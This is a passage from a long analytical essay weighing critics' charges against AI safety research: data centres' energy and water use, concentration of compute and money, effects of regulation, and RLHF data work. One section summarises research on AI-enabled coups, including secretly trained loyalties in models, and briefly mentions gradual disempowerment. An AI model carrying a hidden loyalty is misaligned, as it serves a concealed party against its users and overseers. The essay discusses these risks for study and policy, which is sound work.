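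Some gaps also come from what researchers choose to study. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment. Of the environmental studies, 72 per cent were about energy and carbon dioxide, and fewer than 5 per cent addressed water. They rarely considered materials, land or biodiversity. If safety researchers do little work on water and mining, so do most people who study AI's environmental effects.

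### Two sums that are both right

Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. OpenAI reported about 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day. Multiplying the two gives 600 megawatt-hours a day, or about 0.22 TWh a year, which is less than a two-thousandth of what data centres used in 2025. At that rate, ChatGPT would use as much electricity in about two days as training GPT-3 did. This estimate is rough because it applies one company's energy figure to another's traffic.

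Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If it drew that much power all year, it would use about 8.3 TWh, which is 1.7 per cent of the 2025 total for all data centres and about 38 times the sum for chat.

| What the figure counts | Electricity in a year | Share of data-centre use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
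| 2.5 billion text prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours | 0.22 TWh | 0.05% |
| All web searches, if simple AI queries replaced them (IEA) | under 4 TWh | under 1% |
| One site drawing 946 megawatts all year | 8.3 TWh | 1.7% |
| All data centres in 2025 (IEA) | 485 TWh | 100% |

The figure for the site is an upper limit, because few data centres run at full capacity all year. The world's data centres have a combined capacity of about 120 gigawatts. If they ran at that capacity all year, they would use about 1,050 TWh, roughly twice what they use now.

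The figure for chat is probably too low, since it treats every prompt as a median one, and some prompts use far more energy than the median. Schön and colleagues cite tests in which models that reason at length before answering used over 33 watt-hours on a long prompt. If one prompt in a hundred used that much, the average would be about 0.57 watt-hours and the total would more than double. The calculation also leaves out training, video generation and agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). According to the IEA, reasoning, video and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

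The two figures are useful for different decisions. A student who wonders whether it is wrong to ask a chatbot for help with an essay should look at the energy per prompt, which is very small, at a quarter of a watt-hour. A county official deciding whether the local grid can supply a new data centre needs the figure for the whole site, which can use as much power as a city.

Neither figure is enough to judge whether safety researchers have the wrong priority. The critics object to scaling, so a small number for one median prompt isn't evidence against their complaint. But 8.3 TWh is only 0.03 per cent of the world's electricity, and many industrial sites also use a lot. How fast the total grows, where the electricity comes from and who pays for it matter more.

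### Gas, emissions and household bills

The IEA expects gas to provide about 60 per cent of American data centres' power by 2030, TRT Haber reports. The agency expects coal to provide about half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and renewables to provide about 70 per cent in the European Union. It also expects emissions linked to data centres to rise by 70 per cent by 2030. Its earlier analysis projected that they would double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity.

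By August 2026, developers planned about 180 gigawatts of new gas power for American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity. Plans came to 11 gigawatts in Canada and 4 in the rest of the world. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian report, explains that some operators want gas plants on site because they cannot connect to the grid quickly, but late turbine deliveries will delay much of this capacity.

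Developers' plans are a poor guide to what they will build. Earlier in 2026 the IEA estimated that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas might be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects. For a reliable supply, an operator also needs 30 to 70 per cent more on-site gas capacity than the data centre demands.

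Evidence is mixed on whether data centres raise household bills, as critics often say they do. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA found no consistent connection between growth in data-centre capacity and higher electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs.

A new data centre can raise electricity prices where the grid has little spare capacity, because it may require extra power lines, substations and power stations. If the utility recovers the cost through charges on all its customers, households pay part of it. They can also pay for unused capacity, since operators often reserve a larger connection than they need at first and add servers gradually.

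An AI developer that promises to protect households from higher electricity bills would have to pay for the lines and power stations its site made necessary, as well as the electricity it uses, and keep paying if the site used less than it had reserved. Even then, the extra demand could raise the market price of electricity for everyone in the region until new supply arrived. Such a promise also wouldn't address emissions, because a developer could pay the full cost of a gas plant and the plant would still emit carbon dioxide.

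### Whether safety research assumes a stable world

The broadest charge concerns safety itself. Some critics argue that AI safety researchers assume a physically stable world and never ask whether the available energy and minerals can support scaling.

These critics point out that standard economic models explain growth by capital and labour, and leave out the energy and materials on which both depend. Miners now work poorer ores, so each tonne of metal takes more energy to produce and leaves more waste rock. More expensive sources of oil are replacing those that were easy to extract. Forests and oceans absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and may be losing their capacity to do so. AI data centres need copper and rare earths at the same time as countries need these metals to replace fossil fuels. According to these critics, energy planners and AI developers forecast their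 demand separately, and no one has properly added the two together.

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, covers assessing, building and controlling AI systems. The critics argue that all of this work assumes regulators, electricity grids and supply chains will keep functioning much as they do now, and that safeguards designed for ordinary conditions might fail if that changes. They do not accuse anyone of bad faith. Most safety researchers trained in mathematics, computer science or philosophy, and would not have come across the research on physical limits unless they went looking for it.

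This argument is strongest on safeguards. Suppose a company's safety plan relies on staff who monitor a system, a government institute that tests it, and officials who can order the company to stop. During a long energy crisis, the government might cut the institute's budget, or press the company to release a system early because it seemed likely to help. The model would be no different, but fewer people would be able to catch its mistakes. Safety researchers have written more about how AI could gradually weaken society than about how an already weak society would manage AI.

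An ordinary political crisis could put the same strain on oversight as a shortage of copper, so this concern doesn't depend on minerals running out soon. War in the Middle East disrupted gas supplies in 2026, and the IEA says that data centres themselves have been targets in conflict zones. The risk of political crises strengthens the concern, but it also means that resource limits are only one reason to study the problem.

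The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* has a long section on the environment, so the claim that AI safety researchers never ask about resources is too strong. Some of the figures behind the argument are also contested. In 2021, Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland calculated how much metal the world would need to replace fossil fuels. Carbon Tracker, a think tank, objected that he had overstated the amount by assuming battery types that manufacturers were already abandoning. The estimate for AI is even more uncertain, because the metal content of AI servers is secret. Critics also cite 2023, when land absorbed far less carbon dioxide than usual. One bad year does not establish a permanent decline, although other evidence also suggests one.

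The shortages the IEA describes are mostly of things that factories and construction crews could eventually supply, such as turbines, transformers, memory chips and power lines, so they would cause delays rather than a permanent lack. Data centres would use 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, so they could make a shortage worse without being its main cause. The IEA's analysis of share prices found that investors expected AI to benefit makers of turbines and electrical equipment, but not the energy sector as a whole, because AI's demand was too small.

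The critics have raised a question that safety researchers could study now, which is how well oversight would work under severe strain, but they have not shown that scaling itself requires more than the planet can supply.

### An early error and how far it matters

Andy Masley, a writer who has taught physics, thinks much of the worry about AI and the environment began with a mistake. He says the 284-tonne CO2 estimate that *Stochastic Parrots* took from Strubell and colleagues was about 90 times too high, which would make the true figure roughly 3 tonnes.

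Strubell and colleagues made three wrong assumptions. They assumed that every candidate model was full size, but Google had searched through thousands of designs using small versions and then trained only the winner at full size. They also assumed standard graphics chips, although Google used its own specialised ones, and a typical data centre, which at the time used about 60 per cent extra electricity for cooling and other overheads, when Google's used closer to 10 per cent.

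Masley's complaint that the correction never spread as widely as the error has some support. Schön and colleagues still repeated the original comparison with the lifetime emissions of five cars in December 2025. The $150,000 figure in *Stochastic Parrots* for the cost of a tiny gain in translation quality is probably also too high, because it concerned the same kind of automated search.

The mistake weakens the evidence that the critics had in 2021, but it does not affect the IEA's current totals, which come from server shipments and satellite images. Masley accepts that AI will use more energy than earlier digital products did. His main argument is that people should judge the total relative to the number of users. Comparing the emissions of all Coca-Cola production with those of one family's car, for example, would not show that the family should avoid buying a can. By his calculation,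 training a leading model emits about as much per user as manufacturing a CD.

Dividing a model's training emissions by its number of users is a fair test of whether training is unusually wasteful. It is also a good answer to anyone who compares the emissions from training a model used by hundreds of millions of people with those from one person's flights. It addresses concern about total emissions less well, because the climate responds to the total, and a small amount per person can add up to a large amount if enough people use a product. The comparison also leaves out the energy used to run models, which now probably exceeds the energy used to train them.

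Masley thinks the industry should be allowed to grow to meet demand if people find computing valuable enough to use it on this scale. But the price of a chatbot subscription doesn't include the damage from its emissions, so demand alone cannot show that the benefits exceed the costs. Companies are also building ahead of demand. The IEA notes that data centres now depend on outside investors, whose expectations may be wrong.

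Masley considers AI risk real and serious, and he has written at length about data centres. He has examined the environmental objections and judged most of them weak, so critics who disagree have to dispute his priorities rather than accuse him of ignoring the subject.

### Savings elsewhere and the rebound effect

Another common reply is that AI will save more energy than it uses. Software can already spot faults in electricity grids, and it can help factories waste less. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030.

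Most of these savings are still forecasts, whereas the data centres' consumption is happening now. The savings also depend on conditions that do not yet hold. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle to using more AI. Access to data is another obstacle, since open-data policies cover only a tenth of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the growth of AI infrastructure and the slower reforms needed to support it.

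Savings on the electricity grid do not necessarily require the largest models. A program that monitors electrical transformers can be small and specialised. Schön and colleagues cite research which found that general-purpose generative models used many times more energy than models built for one task. Grid savings may therefore be a good reason to develop monitoring software, but not to train a larger chatbot.

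Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 82 per cent of environmental studies of AI presented its effects as positive. But most of the studies were about particular applications, many of them designed to help the environment, and 92 per cent of these application studies were positive. Only 11 per cent of the environmental studies examined wider effects on behaviour and institutions, and just over half of those were positive.

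In 2025, Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford raised one of those wider effects, the rebound effect, against optimistic accounts of AI. A more efficient technology is cheaper to use, so people may use more of it. If each task takes half the energy but people do three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by 50 per cent.

AI's recent history fits this pattern. The IEA says the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, that increase would have required about fifteen times as many tasks, but the major providers reported only a threefold increase in active users. Some of the remaining growth presumably came from more frequent use, and some from reasoning, agents and training new models.

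Still, rising consumption alongside better efficiency doesn't prove a rebound effect, which is only the part of the growth that efficiency caused. AI use might have grown quickly even if prices had stayed the same. The figures do show that efficiency gains have not yet been enough to reduce total consumption. Anyone who expects them to do so later needs a reason to think demand will slow.

Faster economic growth due to AI could also offset the energy that AI saves. The IEA estimates that this growth could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. That is about the same as the possible 3 per cent saving, although the percentages use slightly different bases. The IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to matter much more than either effect.

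### Harm near the data centre

Even if AI reduced overall emissions, for example by making a steelworks in another country more efficient, that would not lower the bills or refill the reservoir of people who live beside a data centre. The electricity load is also very uneven. Slides from the IEA (2025) compare the electricity use of a large data centre today with that of 100,000 households, the largest under construction with 2 million and the largest announced with 5 million. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grid can supply at its peak.

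The Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, a joint statement by civil-society groups for the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, focuses on harms of this kind as well as on the climate. Its signatories want data centres to run without fossil fuels and to leave enough water and land for local people. They ask governments to cap or place moratoria on data centres' energy demand, and companies to disclose each site's water use, electricity use and fuel mix. They want affected communities to take part in decisions well before a project begins. They also ask for responsible mining and an end to AI contracts for oil and gas exploration.

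One of the statement's main figures, an IEA forecast that data centres could consume over 1,000 TWh by 2026, now looks too high. Data centres consumed less than half of that in 2025, and the IEA now expects them to reach 1,000 TWh in 2030. The older forecast also included cryptocurrencies, which explains part of the difference. The statement's demands about local water and disclosure do not depend on the forecast, because a single site can exhaust a small town's water supply regardless of how much electricity data centres use worldwide.

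More than 100 organisations signed. Most, including the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, work on the environment, digital rights or consumer protection. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with human extinction, also signed. Its signature is evidence against the claim that AI safety researchers have been silent about resource costs, but it doesn't show that they have done much work on them.

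## Concentration of computing power, money and control

The cost of chips, buildings and electricity also limits who can develop advanced AI. Critics say that a few companies control the technology as a result, and that safety researchers ignore this. Estimates of spending and chip ownership roughly show how concentrated AI has become. Whether safety researchers ignore this concentration depends on what kind of power the critics mean.

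### How scaling favours large companies

Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion. If a company spends $1 billion on a model and has 10 million subscribers, it must recover $100 from each. A rival with 500 million subscribers needs only $2 from each, so it can charge less or put the difference into a larger model. These fixed costs include experiments as well as final training runs. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 a larger share went to research and training, and most of that was for experiments.

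Chips are also scarce. Hourly rental prices rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply. In a shortage, suppliers have good reason to favour their largest customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, got slightly over half of its data-centre revenue from five customers in the quarter to January 2026.

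Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure between July and September 2026, and 61 per cent of it went to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents from Google, which competes with it through Google DeepMind. Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data centre and part of another from xAI, a direct rival that now belongs to SpaceX.

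Some cloud companies have also invested in their customers, as Microsoft did in OpenAI and Amazon and Google did in Anthropic. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory that then spends $8 billion on the company's servers, the company gets most of its money back as revenue and keeps its shares in the laboratory. Cloud companies also sell access to the laboratories' models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, before 2026 OpenAI counted 20 per cent of the revenue from these sales as its own, but didn't pay for the compute they used. Anthropic counts all of the revenue, but pays for the compute and gives the cloud companies a share of the income.

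Successful laboratories then have more money to spend on compute. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates where this could lead with a hypothetical case in which two laboratories start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply each year, while the world's supply triples. Their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 36 per cent after two years and 84 per cent after five. The laboratories could not sustain this growth for long, because they would soon be buying most of the chips that factories can make.

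### Who pays and who owns the chips

Capital spending is what a company pays for lasting assets, which for the largest technology companies are now mainly data centres and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. With Oracle included, capital spending over the first nine months equalled 2.3 per cent of American GDP, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's figure, for example, also covers warehouses.

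Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital than their operations bring in, so they have begun to need outside money. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Few companies could raise that much, but dependence on investors also restrains those that can. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

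Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. It estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the five largest American data-centre companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives the amount for each company.

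The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers, is a common way to summarise such figures. It is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share. A market with one owner scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal owners scores 100. Squaring gives large owners extra weight.

| Owner | Planned capital spending, 2026 | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
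|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $195–205 billion | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | not in Fitzgerald's count | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| Total | | 14.25 million | 71.25% | 1,239 |

The other 28.75 per cent belongs to owners whose individual shares are mostly unknown. If those shares are all tiny, they add almost nothing to the index. If none is larger than Oracle's, they add at most about 140 points. The index is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,380, roughly what seven or eight equal owners would produce. American authorities call a market moderately concentrated if its index is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800.

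Measured concentration is lower than the critics' language might suggest, but the index leaves out several kinds of control. It counts Google and Anthropic as unconnected, although Google is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. It also leaves out who uses the compute. OpenAI barely appears as an owner, yet it used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other AI developer by Epoch AI's central estimate. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, though the figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together with Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and xAI, they probably used less than half of the compute in operation.

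Chip supply is more concentrated than chip ownership. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about half of the world's peak AI computing capacity, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates. That share alone adds about 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, and Nvidia's older chips and other suppliers would raise the total. Epoch AI estimates Blackwell's share at 73 per cent for running agents, which depends heavily on a chip's memory.

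The index also does not show where the compute is. Emerging economies have only 17 per cent of the cloud zones that can run AI, according to an OECD report cited in ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026). The index does not cover lobbying or what owners do with their compute.

Newcomers can still enter the market. CoreWeave, Nebius and other specialised cloud companies are growing fast enough to weaken older ones. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it used about 615,000 H100-equivalents. These examples suggest that anyone with billions of dollars can enter, which won't reassure people who worry about the very rich controlling AI.

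### The case against present corporate power

The AI Now Institute has made this criticism most fully. In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argued that a few companies have advantages in data and computing power that rivals cannot match, and present themselves as national champions that governments must protect against China. In *Artificial Power* (2025), they and Kate Brennan argued that the promise of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can, allowed companies to treat their expansion as a public necessity and put off questions about the harm they were already doing. They wanted stronger worker organising and rules that do not rely on companies' promises.

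Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and is president of the messaging service Signal, made a related argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She attributed recent advances in AI to "significantly concentrated data and compute resources" and not to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. That is too strong, since modern language models also depend on research ideas such as the transformer, the design nearly all of them use. Her argument is better at explaining who ended up in control of the technology than why it works, because ideas spread much faster than data centres.

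If Whittaker is right about control, the owners of computing power decide which models exist and what people use them for. Public debate about whether a model might escape human control treats the model as the danger and its owner as the natural choice to guard it, so governments supervise models and leave ownership alone. Hogan and Lepage-Richer's *Extractive AI* makes a similar argument about the environment, that talk of AI's existential threat distracts governments and the public from the environmental damage the industry already causes.

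Spending and ownership figures support the claim that a few companies have a great deal of control, but not the claim that warnings about dangerous models distract from it. To support the second claim, critics would need evidence that officials who worry about losing control of AI give less attention to monopoly than they otherwise would.

In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (July 2026), Schneier and Sanders call the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They report that political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where AI safety was the issue. They argue that both companies benefit from the idea that their products are enormously powerful, so the quarrel is mostly marketing.

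The spending is good evidence of the companies' political power but weaker evidence about their motives, because two companies that really disagreed about regulation would also fund opposite sides. Schneier and Sanders propose remedies that could be adopted without settling whether the companies are sincere: taxes on AI computation, state regulation, public financing of election campaigns, and "Public AI", which public bodies would develop and control.

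Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, connect concentration to resource use. They argue that poorer countries are at a disadvantage because they lack both the computing power to develop AI and the clean electricity to run it responsibly. They also identify a conflict between two of the critics' goals, broad access and lower emissions. If every country built its own data centres, control would be less concentrated, but total emissions could rise. Cheaper models let more people take part, but may have a rebound effect, in which increased use offsets the savings. A critic who wants both goals therefore has to explain how the world would limit total use.

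### What safety researchers have written about power

Some safety researchers have written about the concentration of power. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, worried that a company whose AI could do most human work might earn unprecedented profits while most people lost their income. They proposed that companies sign a binding promise, well in advance, to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Companies might agree because the promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely.

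One per cent of world output is now more than $1 trillion a year. No company has earned that much, so a clause with that threshold would not have redistributed anything yet. It would also transfer only money, leaving the company in control of its AI. The clause is therefore a weak answer to critics of present corporate power, but it shows that people in the safety field were thinking about concentration a year before *Stochastic Parrots*.

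Later work deals more directly with political power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize a country needs help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that could replace those people would remove this check. The authors describe three ways this could happen:

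- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which governments and armies would then adopt without knowing about it.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Some researchers suggest that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful capabilities.

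80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, lists extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. Its profile, also by Hadshar, covers economic routes to power as well as coups. A company that automated its own research might get so far ahead that it could dominate without breaking any law. People in power might also use AI to make it harder for everyone else to understand what was happening and organise against it. The proposed remedies again include wider access and more openness about what AI companies can do. 80,000 Hours, itself a safety organisation, reports in the profile that few people work on the problem.

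*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and others, argues that people could lose influence over governments and companies even if nobody plotted to seize power and every AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers, and that this need weakens if AI does the work. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and a company that uses AI to compete can't easily slow down to keep people involved. The paper recommends that researchers measure how much influence people still have, that governments limit AI's role in important decisions, and that both strengthen institutions that answer to the public.

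Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the effect of AI on governments to the resource curse. A government funded by oil does not need to tax its citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or give them a say. AI could put every government in that position. Drago and Laine propose technical protections against catastrophe, so that fear of it does not justify handing control to a few people. They also propose AI tools that make ordinary workers more valuable, and stronger democratic institutions.

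In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses how autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda could let a government dominate its own people or other countries. China's government worries him most, but he also counts democracies and AI companies like his own among the dangers. His remedies include limits on chip sales to China, legal limits on what democracies can do to their own citizens, and public scrutiny of companies. He also points out that data centres already account for much of America's economic growth and tie the interests of technology companies to those of the government, which he thinks makes the companies reluctant to criticise it. He supports higher taxes on the very rich.

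In September he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination between developers on how fast they advance. The evaluators would give outsiders a better view of what companies do. Coordination is harder to reconcile with the critics' concerns, because competition law exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing to hold back.

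### Future coups and present markets

Most of this work is about how a small group could seize power in the future, or how people in general could lose it. AI Now and Whittaker mainly discuss market power, lobbying and ownership today. The claim that safety researchers are silent about concentrated power is therefore false, but the complaint that they do little work on present corporate power is much more plausible. Among these examples, Amodei's first essay deals with present corporate power most directly, and he runs one of the companies concerned. The 2025 edition of Bengio's report had a section on market concentration, but the next edition dropped it.

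The difference affects which remedies would help. If a court broke Google into four companies, cloud customers would have more choice, and no successor would own a quarter of the world's AI compute. But a leader with loyal AI soldiers would be no less dangerous, and more companies might compete to supply him. Auditing every military AI system for secret loyalties would make a coup harder, but it wouldn't lower the price of renting a chip or stop a company from funding political candidates.

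Still, the two concerns overlap. A group can have sole access to a powerful model only if few others can build one, and fixed costs, scarce chips and cloud ownership help limit how many can. A company that can already influence elections and regulators could also more easily block the audits that safety researchers recommend. Wider access to compute, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of what companies do internally would help with both. Schneier and Sanders support publicly controlled AI as a way to limit corporate profit, and an opponent of coups could support it as a way to prevent any one company from having sole control of the best system.

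Experts in the Delphi study ranked power centralization second among their concerns, so safety researchers and their critics could build on a shared concern. They may find it harder to agree on when the danger begins. A safety researcher may see today's lobbying as a minor problem compared with a future dictatorship. A critic can reply that whoever holds power when dangerous AI systems arrive will help decide how people use them, so present ownership is part of the future problem. This is a strong argument even for someone who cares only about the long term.

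### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Some critics go further and say that safety policy itself concentrates power. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration of their developers, and possibly licences. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made this criticism of the proposal the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*.

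Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which people can use for almost anything, so its developer can't guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. If the law demands this guarantee, a developer can't safely publish the model's weights (its parameters). Only the companies that build the models, and perhaps governments, would then have full access. Everyone else would get a restricted version, and the gap would grow as those with full access used the models to build better ones. Howard thought this power would attract exactly the people who should not have it. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development open, so that people defending themselves would have the same tools as attackers.

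His fear is very close to the third route in *AI-Enabled Coups*, sole access to powerful AI, although he drew the opposite conclusion about safety rules. He and supporters of closed weights disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. It may well do so in software security, because a program's owner can use the same model to find and repair a flaw first. It is less likely to do so with biological weapons, because one attacker could release a disease much faster than millions of people could protect themselves. A developer also can't take weights back once people have copied them. A rule that closed only models with such dangerous abilities would concentrate power less than one that closed every large model, provided that someone could test for those abilities reliably.

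Other critics have focused more on compliance costs and motives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licences would concentrate the market. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. The worry about costs is reasonable in principle. If following a safety law took 100 staff at $300,000 each, it would cost $30 million a year, which is 6 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but less than a five-thousandth of Google's planned capital spending for 2026.

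Legislators have mostly responded by exempting smaller developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The act also offers a small remedy for concentration by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

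The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not exempt small companies that train such models from the resulting duties, though it excuses developers of smaller open models from some paperwork. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a general-purpose model, so Howard's main fear has not come true in either place.

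The thresholds could reach smaller companies over time. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took Meta 30.84 million chip-hours and about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million chip-hours, or $162 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so after five years the same training run would cost about $44 million ($162 million ÷ 1.3^5). A company of modest size could pay that. California's revenue test would still exempt such a company from most of the duties, but a threshold based only on computing power would cover it unless officials raised the threshold.

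These laws are so new that there is little direct evidence of how they have affected competition. Their timing suggests that they are not the main cause of concentration. The five companies' share of AI compute rose from 63 to 71 per cent between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the European duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and California's law took effect after that period.

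Regulation can help large companies, at least for a while, without exempting them from anything. One example is Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of them. The concentration index for these companies rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share, but both changes had faded by the end of that year. The privacy law had no general exemption for small companies, so a law with a high revenue threshold might have a smaller effect.

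The clearest sign of policy concentrating compute is the American limits on chip exports, which Amodei and many others concerned with AI safety support. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That estimate excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. The limits are intended to keep advanced chips from China, but they also gave Chinese customers a reason to buy at home. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, so a policy that concentrated ownership in American companies may eventually give Nvidia a stronger competitor.

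## Data workers and the movement of researchers into a few companies

Critics say that AI depends on hidden, low-paid data work and that skilled researchers are gathering in a few companies, which leaves fewer people able to check those companies from outside. Payslips, contracts and interviews can show whether much of the complaint about data work is true. The complaint about researchers depends on where they work and what they could have studied elsewhere.

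### From a rater's screen to a trained model

RLHF came out of safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. The robot learned the move from about 900 of these choices, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. The method appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise the behaviour they want even when they can't specify it.

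By 2022 OpenAI was using RLHF on language models. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. The work went in four steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons (9 × 8 ÷ 2).
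3. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that fitted the rankings. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), which is 73 per cent for a lead of one point and 95 per cent for three.
4. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stopped the language model from drifting too far from its earlier version.

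After the second step, the reward model scores answers in place of the contractors, and it can score far more than 40 people could read. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By that measure, a modest amount of paid human judgement improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

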